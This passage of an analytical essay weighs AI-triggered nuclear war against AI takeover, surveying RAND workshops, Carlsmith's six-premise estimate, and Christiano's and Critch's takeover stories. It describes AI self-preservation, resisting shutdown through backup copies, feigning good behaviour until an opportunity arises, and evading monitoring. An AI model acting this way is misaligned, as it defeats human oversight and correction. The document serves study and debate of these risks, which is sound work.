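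Experts at one workshop disagreed about whether AI could track an enemy's launchers, and those who knew more about how AI fails were less worried about this route to war. When the workshop split into groups, a group dominated by nuclear specialists concluded that AI could do it. A group that included a prominent machine-learning expert disagreed, because machine-learning systems are easy to fool and states would learn to hide their launchers from them.

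Which of them was right depends on whether AI helps the side that hides as much as the side that searches. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), which Geist co-wrote, still treats "hiding versus finding" as one of four contests that AI could change, and advises US forces to look for ways to use AI in deception. If deception keeps pace with detection, launchers should remain hard to find. But deception could also make war more likely if one side came to believe that it could fool the other's warning system and strike unnoticed.

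### A mistaken picture of the enemy

AI could also mislead leaders about what is happening, even when they make the decisions themselves. In the blockade example, a president trusts a system that has mistaken an exercise for preparations to attack.

Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 an AI system would play parts of military wargames better than any human. They worried that officials would therefore trust it too much. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so the system would have no real cases to learn from, and simulations may share their designers' mistakes. Human advisers have the same problem. An enemy would also try to deceive the system. The enemy could hack it or corrupt its training data, perhaps by setting false precedents in peacetime. The enemy could even move its forces in a pattern chosen to make a fully trained system reach the wrong conclusion,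 possibly without needing access to the system.

Workshop participants disagreed about whether leaders would listen to such a system. Some were sure nobody would let a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, while others could imagine getting used to it. Their views seemed to differ by age, with younger participants more comfortable with the idea. If so, the people in charge by 2040 may be more willing to rely on AI than those who wrote the present rules.

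Singer is one of the doubters. He argues that political leaders are too confident in themselves to follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. But he also describes how AI-made images have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Self-confidence doesn't protect leaders from this kind of influence, because a president who believes a fake video doesn't feel that he is deferring to a machine. Advice can also shape a person's judgement without contradicting it. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) similarly argues that military automation can move decisions from people to machines without anyone choosing or fully understanding the change.

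Singer also expects people to misjudge AI itself. Railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the defender in the First World War, but many leaders had believed they favoured the attacker, which encouraged them to move quickly. He sees a similar belief today that AI gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. He therefore recommends educating political and military leaders about what AI can do.

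Better information could also prevent wars. Geist and Lohn note that reliable early warning would reduce false alarms, and that good intelligence on all sides would make an attack harder to prepare in secret. Participants in their workshops agreed that the riskiest period would come just after AI gained a new ability, before people understood its limits. Later systems might make fewer mistakes than humans. But this would help only if both sides had similar access to the technology, since the side that could see less would feel exposed. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, objects that most writing on AI and war concentrates on risks and ethics and neglects the bargaining advantages that better information gives a state. Lists of routes to war therefore call for some caution, because they usually leave out the crises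 that AI could calm.

### Less time to check

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), the computer had misread sunlight glinting off the tops of clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had time to doubt the report and told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

The fourth route shortens that time. Hypersonic glide weapons do this because they are detected later, not because they are much faster than ordinary long-range missiles. Singer says leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the early days and later dropped them. A president with less than ten minutes to decide would have to choose among early ideas.

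A president's ten-minute deadline for choosing a response matters most if the government expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first strike. A government that is sure its submarines will survive can wait to see whether the warheads land before it decides how to reply. Shorter warning times and threats to nuclear forces are therefore much more dangerous together than separately, and easing either one would also make the other less dangerous.

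It is also unclear how much of this danger comes from AI. The guidance systems that Singer describes make rapid adjustments in flight and have little in common with the general-purpose systems that worry alignment researchers. A war that followed a shorter warning time would count as AI-triggered only if it would not have happened with cruder guidance, which would be very hard to prove afterwards.

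### Why analysts can rank an unlikely war first

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, all then at RAND, published a longer list in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025, under the title *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. RAND summarises the six as follows:

- AI gives a state a large military or economic advantage, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
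- Leaders attack because they fear that a rival is about to gain such an advantage.
- AI reduces the human and material cost of fighting, so aggression looks easier.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders start a conflict abroad to distract people at home.
- AI takes military action that nobody intended, through an accident or loss of control.
- AI gives leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

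Burdette and his colleagues conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. Institutions, human oversight and crisis management reduce the risk further.

Deterrence is the best restraint on the first three routes, because a state with better AI and cheaper drones can still lose its cities. Oversight and crisis management matter more for accidents and bad advice, because they give someone a chance to notice the mistake. A leader who wanted a distraction from unrest at home would presumably pick an enemy weaker than a nuclear power.

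However, most of these answers assume that deterrence will keep working, and Geist and Lohn worried mainly that AI would undermine it. Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. Burdette and his colleagues are probably right that a major war is unlikely if AI leaves both sides' second-strike forces secure. Otherwise, deterrence, the strongest of the restraints they describe, weakens just when leaders are most afraid.

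Someone can think an AI-triggered war is improbable and still rank it above takeover, because a ranking only compares the two risks. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a great-power war in the next 20 years at 10% without AI and 12% with it, and assumes that AI prevents no wars. If a war broke out, the odds would be five to one that it would have happened anyway, so the analyst could reasonably say that AI would probably not be the cause. But AI would still add two percentage points to the risk of war, which is four times the risk of takeover if the analyst puts that at 0.5% over the same period.

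Not all of these analysts compare war with AI takeover. Singer compares humans starting a nuclear war with an AI launching one, which is a different question from whether AI systems could permanently take control. Burdette and his colleagues compare ways to start a war with the forces that prevent it. Their work is consistent with ranking war above takeover, but readers mostly have to supply the takeover half of the comparison themselves.

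### RAND's study of extinction

One RAND team examined the danger that many alignment researchers rank first. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed the project and explained its results in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He says pandemics and nuclear war are more tangible concerns to him than "AI doom", but he means nuclear war from any cause, not only from AI.

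Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, so the study gives no probability. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction. The study examines three possible means: nuclear weapons, diseases and changes to the climate.

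The team found no plausible way for AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, it couldn't target everyone, because people live in too many places. Bombing the most flammable areas would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Billions might die, but some people would probably survive and could eventually rebuild the population.

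Diseases were more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand would be enough for the species to recover. But someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and AI could help spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off, so the AI would have to reach them some other way.

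Ordinary global warming would also leave places to live, such as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to get these gases produced without international monitors stopping it.

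Vermeer says that none of this could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as missiles or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without human support once society began to collapse

On extinction, the study's results give more reason to worry about AI than about war, though people sometimes cite it for the opposite conclusion. If a hostile AI with every warhead in the world could not kill everyone, then a nuclear war between governments, which would have no reason to try, almost certainly could not. A hostile AI might also use the two methods that the team could not rule out without starting a war. Vermeer's team started from the security side and ranked AI above war as an extinction risk, as the superforecasters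 did in the 2022 tournament.

### Do these analyses assume that AI stays weak?

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, objected that an AI far more intelligent than RAND's researchers would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods they thought of. It also argued that the study set too high a threshold, because a conqueror does not need to kill everyone. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could take as long as it needed to kill the rest, if it wanted to.

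The second objection is stronger. An AI that wanted control rather than extinction would not need the first item on Vermeer's list, or the fourth if it kept people alive to run the power stations. It would still need to control important physical systems and to deceive or persuade people for long enough, so a takeover would be easier than extinction but not necessarily easy. Rotterdam is weak evidence on this point because the Germans had an army in the country when the Dutch surrendered, and they lost control five years later.

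The first objection is harder to assess. One commenter asked the Observatory for an example of another method, and another pointed out that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question. The Observatory concedes that calculations could do little to prove or disprove its scenario.

Alignment researchers can object more broadly that security analysts find war more worrying because they imagine AI staying roughly as capable as it is now. This is true of some analysts. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explicitly limits its discussion to existing technology, though it adds that many of its points could apply to later systems.

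Geist and Lohn considered AI that far exceeds humans at increasingly complex tasks but still makes mistakes and remains worse than people at some things. They set aside superintelligence, meaning AI that hopelessly outmatches humans. If it were benevolent, they reasoned, it would prevent nuclear war, and if it were hostile, nuclear weapons would be only one of many ways for it to destroy humanity. Either way, a nuclear strategist would have little left to study. That is a sensible way to limit a paper about nuclear weapons, but it excludes takeover without assessing how likely it is. Their paper is therefore evidence that AI could make nuclear war more likely, but not that war is a greater danger than takeover.

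The workshop participants whom Geist and Lohn call "Alarmists" were the most worried about AI upsetting the nuclear balance, and they also tended to expect that superintelligence would eventually arrive and would probably destroy humanity.

Other security analysts have written directly about much more capable systems. In the same year as the article on six routes to war, Mueller contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and Mitre was one of the series editors. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) introduces eight scenarios for a world with AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, including one in which it strengthens America's rivals, especially China. Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the US Marine Corps University Press, expects AI to exceed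 human cognitive ability within about a decade and to overturn strategic thought completely.

Vermeer also thinks it plausible that someone could, perhaps unintentionally, create an AI with all four things it would need to cause extinction. He notes that developers have already seen AI systems capable of scheming and deception. He opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain, but he supports research on AI safety.

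The complaint applies to Singer differently. He allows that one country's AI might become so much better than everyone else's that its lead would be permanent, which is about as much capability as any alignment researcher assumes. He then asks how frightened the other countries would be, but not whether the country that built the system could control it.

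## How do alignment researchers get from AI to a takeover?

Singer leaves out whether a country that built a far superior AI system could control it, and alignment researchers start from that question. In their usual argument, someone builds very capable AI systems that pursue goals, some of which the developers did not intend. Power helps with almost any goal, so these systems try to get it. People fail to correct them in time and permanently lose control.

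The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke this chain into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and put a probability on each. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He considered only disasters before 2070, because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether he was right.

### Six premises

The systems that worry Carlsmith have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. Their plans draw on a model of the world accurate enough to predict what they would gain from having power over people. A chess program plans well but has no model of anything outside the game, so it would not qualify.

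Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The last two columns are simple arithmetic on Carlsmith's figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Chance that the chain holds this far | Total risk if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
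| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The total is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

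He gave the premise about safe systems only a 40% probability because he saw strong considerations on both sides. Training gives developers little direct control over a system's goals. On the other hand, a system only has to be safe in the situations it actually encounters. Testing would reveal many problems, and the threat of lawsuits or regulation would discourage companies from releasing a system they had doubts about.

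A disaster could also pass Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage many times over and still leave people firmly in charge. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, according to an estimate he cites.

### Why power helps with almost any goal

Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns. Because of a flaw in its goals, it sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. That could do serious harm, but engineers can replace the system. The system would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who came to switch it off. Both would help it get electricity to town A, even though nobody gave it the goal of acquiring computers or surviving.

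Agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, an idea that writers on AI call instrumental convergence. Carlsmith takes a list of such means from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An agent can usually achieve more if it continues to exist, keeps its present goals, becomes more intelligent, develops better technology and acquires more resources. Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, makes a similar point in the Aspen Strategy Group's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*. An autonomous system has to make sure it survives if it is to have the best chance of achieving almost any long-term goal, including one that people gave it.

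One objection is that many intelligent people don't seek power. Carlsmith answers that most people would have to work very hard to get much of it, and that laws and ethics also restrain them. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, though few devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company. This is a good answer, but it also partly supports the sceptics. If circumstances restrain ambitious people, then developers might restrain an AI system by limiting its opportunities, even if its goals are not quite right.

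Developers might also train a system so that plans for gaining power never occur to it, much as most people never consider murder. Carlsmith thinks this is possible, since companies will train hard against any power-seeking they can see. But he finds it hard to picture a system that pursues a flawed goal, understands how power would serve that goal, and still consistently ignores the possibility. He also says that instrumental convergence is a claim about how real systems will behave, which could turn out to be false, and that it is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

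If the claim is true, a takeover differs from other technological disasters because the AI would work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or to outwit the people cleaning it up.

### How correction could fail

Carlsmith allows that the first AI system to seek power might fail. He thinks people might see a series of worsening failures, in which AI systems steal money or seize infrastructure, and might contain each one. Governments could respond with new laws or bans. There are precedents for such restraint, since nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors and scientists have not cloned humans. Nuclear weapons have also spread less than Carlsmith thinks he would have expected in 1950.

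He nevertheless sees several ways in which correction could fail:

- AI takes over much of AI research, and its abilities grow faster than institutions can react.
- Nobody finds a method of alignment that keeps working as systems become more capable.
- Safe systems cost more or do less, so careful developers lose ground to careless ones.
- Misaligned systems behave well long after their release, because they would probably lose if they acted too soon.

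Competition between countries makes the third problem worse, because a government that regulates its own companies may fear that a rival won't. The fourth problem is the most troubling for anyone who relies on a warning, because someone who saw ten years of good behaviour could not tell whether the system shared its makers' goals or was waiting for a better opportunity.

The loss of control might then be permanent because the systems would try to stop people from regaining it. Carlsmith gives the example of a system with so many backup copies that people could delete them all only by shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer.

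### How far the total depends on each premise

Halving the probability of any one premise halves the total. Becoming certain of a premise raises the total most for the premises with the lowest probabilities. Someone who was certain that people would want to build these systems, but agreed with Carlsmith about everything else, would raise the total only from 5.1% to 6.4%. Certainty that safe systems are much harder to build would raise it to 12.8%, as would certainty that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into permanent disempowerment.

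Carlsmith could therefore have reached his later figure of more than 10% without dramatically changing his mind. Raising both of his 40% estimates to 57%, for example, would give 10.4%. His note gives only the new total, so it is unclear which premises he reconsidered. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

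A group of superforecasters later assessed the same premises, giving their final answers in May 2023. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the early steps, giving 80% to the arrival of such systems and 58% to the premise that safe ones would be much harder to build. But they gave 25% to a trillion-dollar failure, compared with his 65%, and 5% to its growing into permanent disempowerment, compared with his 40%. Changing only his 40% to their 5% would have lowered his total to 0.6%. The superforecasters mostly accepted that people would build dangerous systems, but they were more confident than Carlsmith that people could stop them.

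Multiplying probabilities can also give too low an estimate if people forget that each failure makes the next more likely. Suppose that alignment is either hard or easy, with equal chances, and that a disaster requires three failures. Each failure has a 90% chance if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Someone who considers each failure separately would give each a 50% chance and multiply these to get 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because the first failure is strong evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the other two more likely.

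The superforecasters may have made this mistake. Their separate answers multiply to about 0.2%, but they gave 1% when they estimated the whole risk directly. Part of the difference could be because these figures are medians, and the product of the separate medians need not equal the median for the whole risk.

Carlsmith knew about the problem and tried a version with only three premises. He gave a 65% chance that the systems would arrive, 35% that they would be difficult to make safe, and 20% that an existential catastrophe would occur if both were true, which again comes to about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

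A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without strong incentives, or a system that lacks one of the three properties might still seek power. Carlsmith calls the product of his estimates a lower bound for this reason, and would add a percentage point or two. Christiano goes further in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, saying that one could remove almost any danger from his list and some risk would remain.

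Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the argument around and ask what could save humanity. They name four possibilities:

- Scientists never manage to build AI that is powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Humanity bans it.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity needs only one of these to succeed. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the risk is 6.25%. At 90% each, the risk falls to 0.01%, and at 10% it rises to 66%. These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover thousands of years and include terrorists who use AI.

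Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, since a much lower figure requires great confidence in some of the safeguards. That conclusion depends on how they divided up the problem. Someone who has no idea whether any safeguard will work, and so gives each a 50% chance, would get a risk of 6.25% with four safeguards but only 1.6% with six, without having learned anything about AI. Their demand that sceptics say which safeguard they expect to work is more useful than the estimate.

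### Takeovers by many systems

Carlsmith's premises do not require one dominant AI. Other alignment researchers have described how many systems could take control together, and their accounts are closer to security analysts' concerns.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways AI could lead to a takeover. In one, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force that rewards its AI for reducing reported crime may get a system that discourages complaints and hides its own failures. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually society becomes so complicated that they need AI to do this too, and they train that AI on measures with similar flaws. A country that stopped using AI this way would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

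In the other story, some AI systems learn to seek influence. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training, and a system that seeks influence will perform well in order to be used. If developers then favour systems that seem trustworthy, they also reward those that are best at appearing trustworthy. Nothing dramatic happens until society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. After that, the systems gain more from disobeying than from behaving well. A takeover may also happen without a visible disaster, with military leaders giving an order one day and finding that it has no effect.

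In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) puts more of the blame on competition. In his main story, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and the ones that hold back lose business. The automated companies then trade with each other too fast for regulators to follow. They sell people cheap goods, so nobody can easily show a court that they do harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies threaten humanity, they are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. They gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

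Critch then changes the details so that software replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate themselves instead of losing their customers. The ending stays the same because competition pushes someone to take each step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out its parts. He cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work on structural risk as a related view. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

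Misalignment is still important to his story, because competition explains why nobody stops the companies but does not fully explain why their software does something so bad for people. Training has left the software with goals that nobody chose or fully understands. If it reliably did what its owners and customers wanted, it is hard to see why it would use up the oxygen.

Some of these accounts sound gentler than their writers intend. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman complained that readers would not realise the scenario involved robot armies. He argued that every effective army would be robotic by then, so whoever controlled the AI would control military force. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of the influence he had in mind. But he expected humans to lose before machines could defeat a united humanity, because there are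 easier ways to fail than losing a war.

Shulman also described an outcome in which AI systems take over the United States and China, including their armies, while Japan's AI and army stay under human control, and the AI-run and human-run states continue side by side. An alignment researcher would say that most of the disaster had already happened, but a Japanese defence planner would still have to deter two hostile great powers.

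### Where war fits in

War plays several roles in these writings. Critch treats it as a danger in its own right. In a passage quoted in the notice for an *AI alignment reading group*, he names wars and economies as relatively obvious examples of the processes he describes, some of which he thinks could threaten humanity's existence. War fits his definition well because it can continue after almost everyone who started it has gone.

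Bengio also treats rivalry between states as a cause of takeover. He warns that developers may carelessly release an uncontrollable AI under pressure from a military or commercial arms race. He adds that authoritarian governments with nuclear weapons might do anything to avoid losing the race, which is close to Singer's fear of preventive war. He therefore wants an international treaty, partly to reassure those governments, and research into ways of verifying it.

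Christiano gives war a smaller role. When Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, listed several disasters that the two stories left out, Christiano replied that he was describing what happens if alignment fails under fairly ordinary conditions. He mentioned war as something that could make matters worse. He also thinks the final breakdown would probably come during a period of weakness, such as a conflict between states or a serious cyberattack, because that is when society would first be unable to recover. Wei Dai still worried that readers who remember one vivid story will come to think it is the main or only risk.

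Christiano also explains why a war could be a smaller loss than an AI takeover. His second story might look much like an ordinary conflict while it was happening. For him, the key difference is that a takeover leaves behind powerful systems that people probably cannot remove. The survivors of a war would not face such systems at first, but they might later, since frightened and hostile governments might rebuild their AI programmes with even less care.

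Nuclear deterrence, which Burdette and his colleagues count among the main restraints on war, might not work against an AI. Carlsmith writes that a misaligned system may have no "return address" for retaliation. It could keep copies of itself in many countries, and biological weapons would not affect it. He also notes that people would have advantages, because the world's infrastructure suits human needs. A nuclear war would threaten an AI that still depended on power stations and chip factories, so deterrence might restrain it for a time.

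These views make the two dangers hard to count separately. Suppose an alignment researcher puts the risk of takeover at 10% and thinks half of it exists only because rival states are rushing. A security analyst could accept both numbers and attribute five of those ten percentage points to rivalry between states. The researcher would still count all ten as takeover, because an AI ends up in control.

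### AI as a normal technology

AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* (2024) describes the argument from powerful, goal-directed AI as the most suggestive case for extinction, though not a conclusive one. It also lists general reasons for doubt: extinction is very rare, so a claim that it is coming needs strong support; nobody has tested whether this style of reasoning gives correct answers; and few concrete scenarios seem realistic.

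Christiano replies to the last complaint that any precise story will be very unlikely, even if the general danger is real. This is correct, but it leaves the sceptic with little to check. Carlsmith shares some of the doubts. He says his whole picture feels like one very specific way for the future to go, and that such visions are usually wrong. He also says that the people he mostly discusses the subject with are heavily selected for being worried about it.

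Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a fuller alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which changed the world only after people had turned them into products, reorganised their work around them and learned to trust them. That process usually takes decades. They also argue that intelligence doesn't give a system power unless people grant it, and that a company would normally want to see a system succeed at less important work before trusting it with anything critical. In their view, people can control a machine without perfecting its goals, for example by limiting its access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it.

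Most of this applies to the later steps of Carlsmith's argument, where the superforecasters also disagreed with him. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that someone will build very capable AI and still doubt that it would escape its limits and disempower everyone. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, and they prefer policies that would make society more resilient whether or not the danger is real.

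A possible answer to their point about trust follows from Carlsmith's argument. If a misaligned system understands that good behaviour will earn it more important work, its success at unimportant work is weak evidence of its goals. But the system would have to keep up the deception for a long time, while its developers could examine it and test many copies. Carlsmith calls this kind of deception a fairly specific behaviour and is unsure how common it would be.

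Cappelen and his colleagues argue that more powerful AI needs more reliable safeguards, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make them. This is a serious problem over the thousands of years they consider, but much less so over the next twenty. In Critch's story, companies move quickly because any that waits for others to test the software goes out of business. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect law and habit to slow the whole industry down. Their view is more convincing for hospitals and power stations, where regulators can forbid a hasty change, than for software companies that can give an AI new responsibilities in an afternoon.

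The two sides have since narrowed their disagreement. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and may take over within a few years. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system that could match the best humans at all kinds of mental work. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. Much of the argument therefore returns to Carlsmith's first premise and how suddenly it might come true.

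The normal-technology view gives people a reason to rank takeover low, but not necessarily to rank AI-triggered war high. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their essay. If armed forces also adopt AI slowly, some dangers to nuclear forces should develop slowly too. But a government could still start a preventive war because it fears losing the AI race, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and no decisive lead in AI is possible.

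## Is AI a tool in human hands or an actor in its own right?

Every version of the takeover argument depends on AI systems pursuing goals of their own, or at least behaving as if they did. Security analysts usually begin by asking who might want to do harm, and the answer is normally a person, a group or a government. If they don't accept an AI system as a possible answer, they exclude takeover from the analysis before estimating how likely it is.

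### A formula with no entry for takeover

American intelligence and homeland security agencies commonly assess dangers with a short formula, which the Federation of American Scientists adopts in *Converging Risks*:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the actors who could cause harm, vulnerability the weaknesses that would let them succeed, and consequence the damage if they did. Threat is itself a product:

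threat = intent × capability

The formula multiplies its terms, so if any term is zero, the risk is zero. An allied navy could sink every ship in a harbour but has no wish to, so the harbour master doesn't plan for an attack.

AI-triggered war fits this formula easily because an analyst can fill in every term without deciding whether AI is a tool or an actor. A rival government supplies the intent. AI can increase that government's capability by helping it find missiles, increase the other side's vulnerability by giving leaders a false picture of the situation, and worsen the consequences by leaving less time to stop an escalation.

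Takeover is harder to enter into the formula. The AI may be very capable, its overseers may be careless, and the consequence could hardly be larger. But if AI is only a tool, it intends nothing, and presumably its makers don't intend to lose control of it either. Intent is then zero, which makes both the threat and the risk zero. An analyst can reach this result without considering any of Carlsmith's premises, because the formula has no place for a danger that nobody intends.

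The Federation warns against treating the formula as a literal equation because its terms affect each other. It gives the example of polio vaccination, which reduced both people's vulnerability and the effective threat from the virus. The example also shows that analysts already stretch the idea of intent. The Federation counts polio as a threat because it reliably spreads and does harm, even though a virus has no intent.

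An AI system could enter the formula in a similar way. Risk assessors need to know whether the system would keep acting in ways nobody intended and whether it would adjust when people tried to stop it. Neither requires feelings or consciousness. A virus can adjust only by evolving, but a system that plans could adjust much faster.

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. A considerable number tied the loss of control to AI becoming conscious, sentient or self-aware, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues object that nobody can verify or refute such scenarios, and that the scenarios draw attention away from the companies and institutions that build and use AI.

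That is a fair criticism of those papers, but it doesn't apply to Carlsmith's argument, which assumes only systems that plan and understand what power would let them do. Bareis and colleagues also deliberately limited their search to papers in two academic databases, which left out the forum posts and unreviewed reports where alignment researchers make many of their arguments.

### When a weakness creates the threat

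In most security work, the hostile party exists before anyone finds a weakness, just as a burglar exists before he finds an unlocked window. The Federation of American Scientists argues that advanced AI could change this, because a failure of training or oversight might itself create the hostile party.

Training may leave a system with goals that nobody chose, and testing may miss them if the system can recognise a test. A company then gives the system tools, memory and privileged access to other computers, because it is not much use without them. In terms of the formula, something like intent can develop during training and go unnoticed in testing, and deployment adds to capability.

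Such a system could then exploit any weakness that a human attacker would. It could also create new ones, for example by hiding a way back into an important network.

Suppose, as a rough simplification, that the threat from an AI system grows in proportion to the weakness of its oversight. Vulnerability then enters the risk formula twice, once directly and once through threat, so the risk depends on its square. Halving the weakness would cut the risk to a quarter, whereas better locks that halve a house's weakness only halve the risk of burglary. Likewise, a company that lets its oversight become twice as weak to keep up with a rival would quadruple the risk. Nobody knows the real relationship, but neglect will do more damage than the usual formula predicts whenever one weakness raises two of its terms.

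The Federation compares a highly capable AI system with an insider, such as an employee who already has the passwords and knows where everything is. This comparison is useful to security agencies, which have long experience of insiders. They limit each person's access, record what people do, and require two people to approve the most dangerous actions.

The two-person rule works because two employees seldom have the same grievance. But two copies of one AI system might well have the same flawed goal, so having one check the other would give much less protection. An agency that treated AI as an ordinary insider could therefore overestimate its security.

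### Three views of who acts

The Federation describes three views of where AI is heading. The third includes the possibility that AI will become a threat actor, though the Federation does not itself say this will happen. It finds six disagreements among the three views, the first of which is about who acts.

| View | Who acts | Main worries |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage | The people and institutions that promote, buy and use AI | Fraud, wasted investment, and systems in use before they work properly |
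| Normal technology | People working with AI, and the organisations that rebuild themselves around it | Unreliable systems in critical places, too much trust in them, and dangerous abilities in more hands |
| Autonomous power | AI systems as well as people | Concentrated power, and loss of control over systems far more capable than humans |

On the middle view, the actor is often a human and an AI system together. In the blockade example, explaining the war requires both the president, who decided to strike, and the warning system, which determined what the president had to decide about.

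The normal-technology and autonomous-power views match up poorly with the division between security analysts and alignment researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who named the normal-technology view, are computer scientists who left military AI out of their essay. Zweibelson, writing for the US Marine Corps University Press, expects AI to exceed human abilities and overturn strategic thought. Critch writes about takeover but puts much of the blame on competition between companies, which is closer to the middle view than to a story about one scheming machine.

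People who share either view can still rank the two risks differently. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype can still fear a war that starts because an army overestimated AI and bought a bad warning system. Someone who expects AI to become an autonomous power might also rank war first. The Federation notes that states compete based on what they expect, so AI could upset the strategic balance before anyone has built a superhuman system. Singer fears that a government might attack because it expects to lose the AI race for good. That government's reason to attack grows stronger the more powerful it thinks AI will become.

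It is hard to rank takeover first without believing that AI could become an actor, but many people could believe that and still worry more about war.

### What AI experts think about control

Field (2025) asked AI experts about this directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the overall share who agreed with four of the statements, followed by the average rating in each professional group.

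| Statement | Agreed | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
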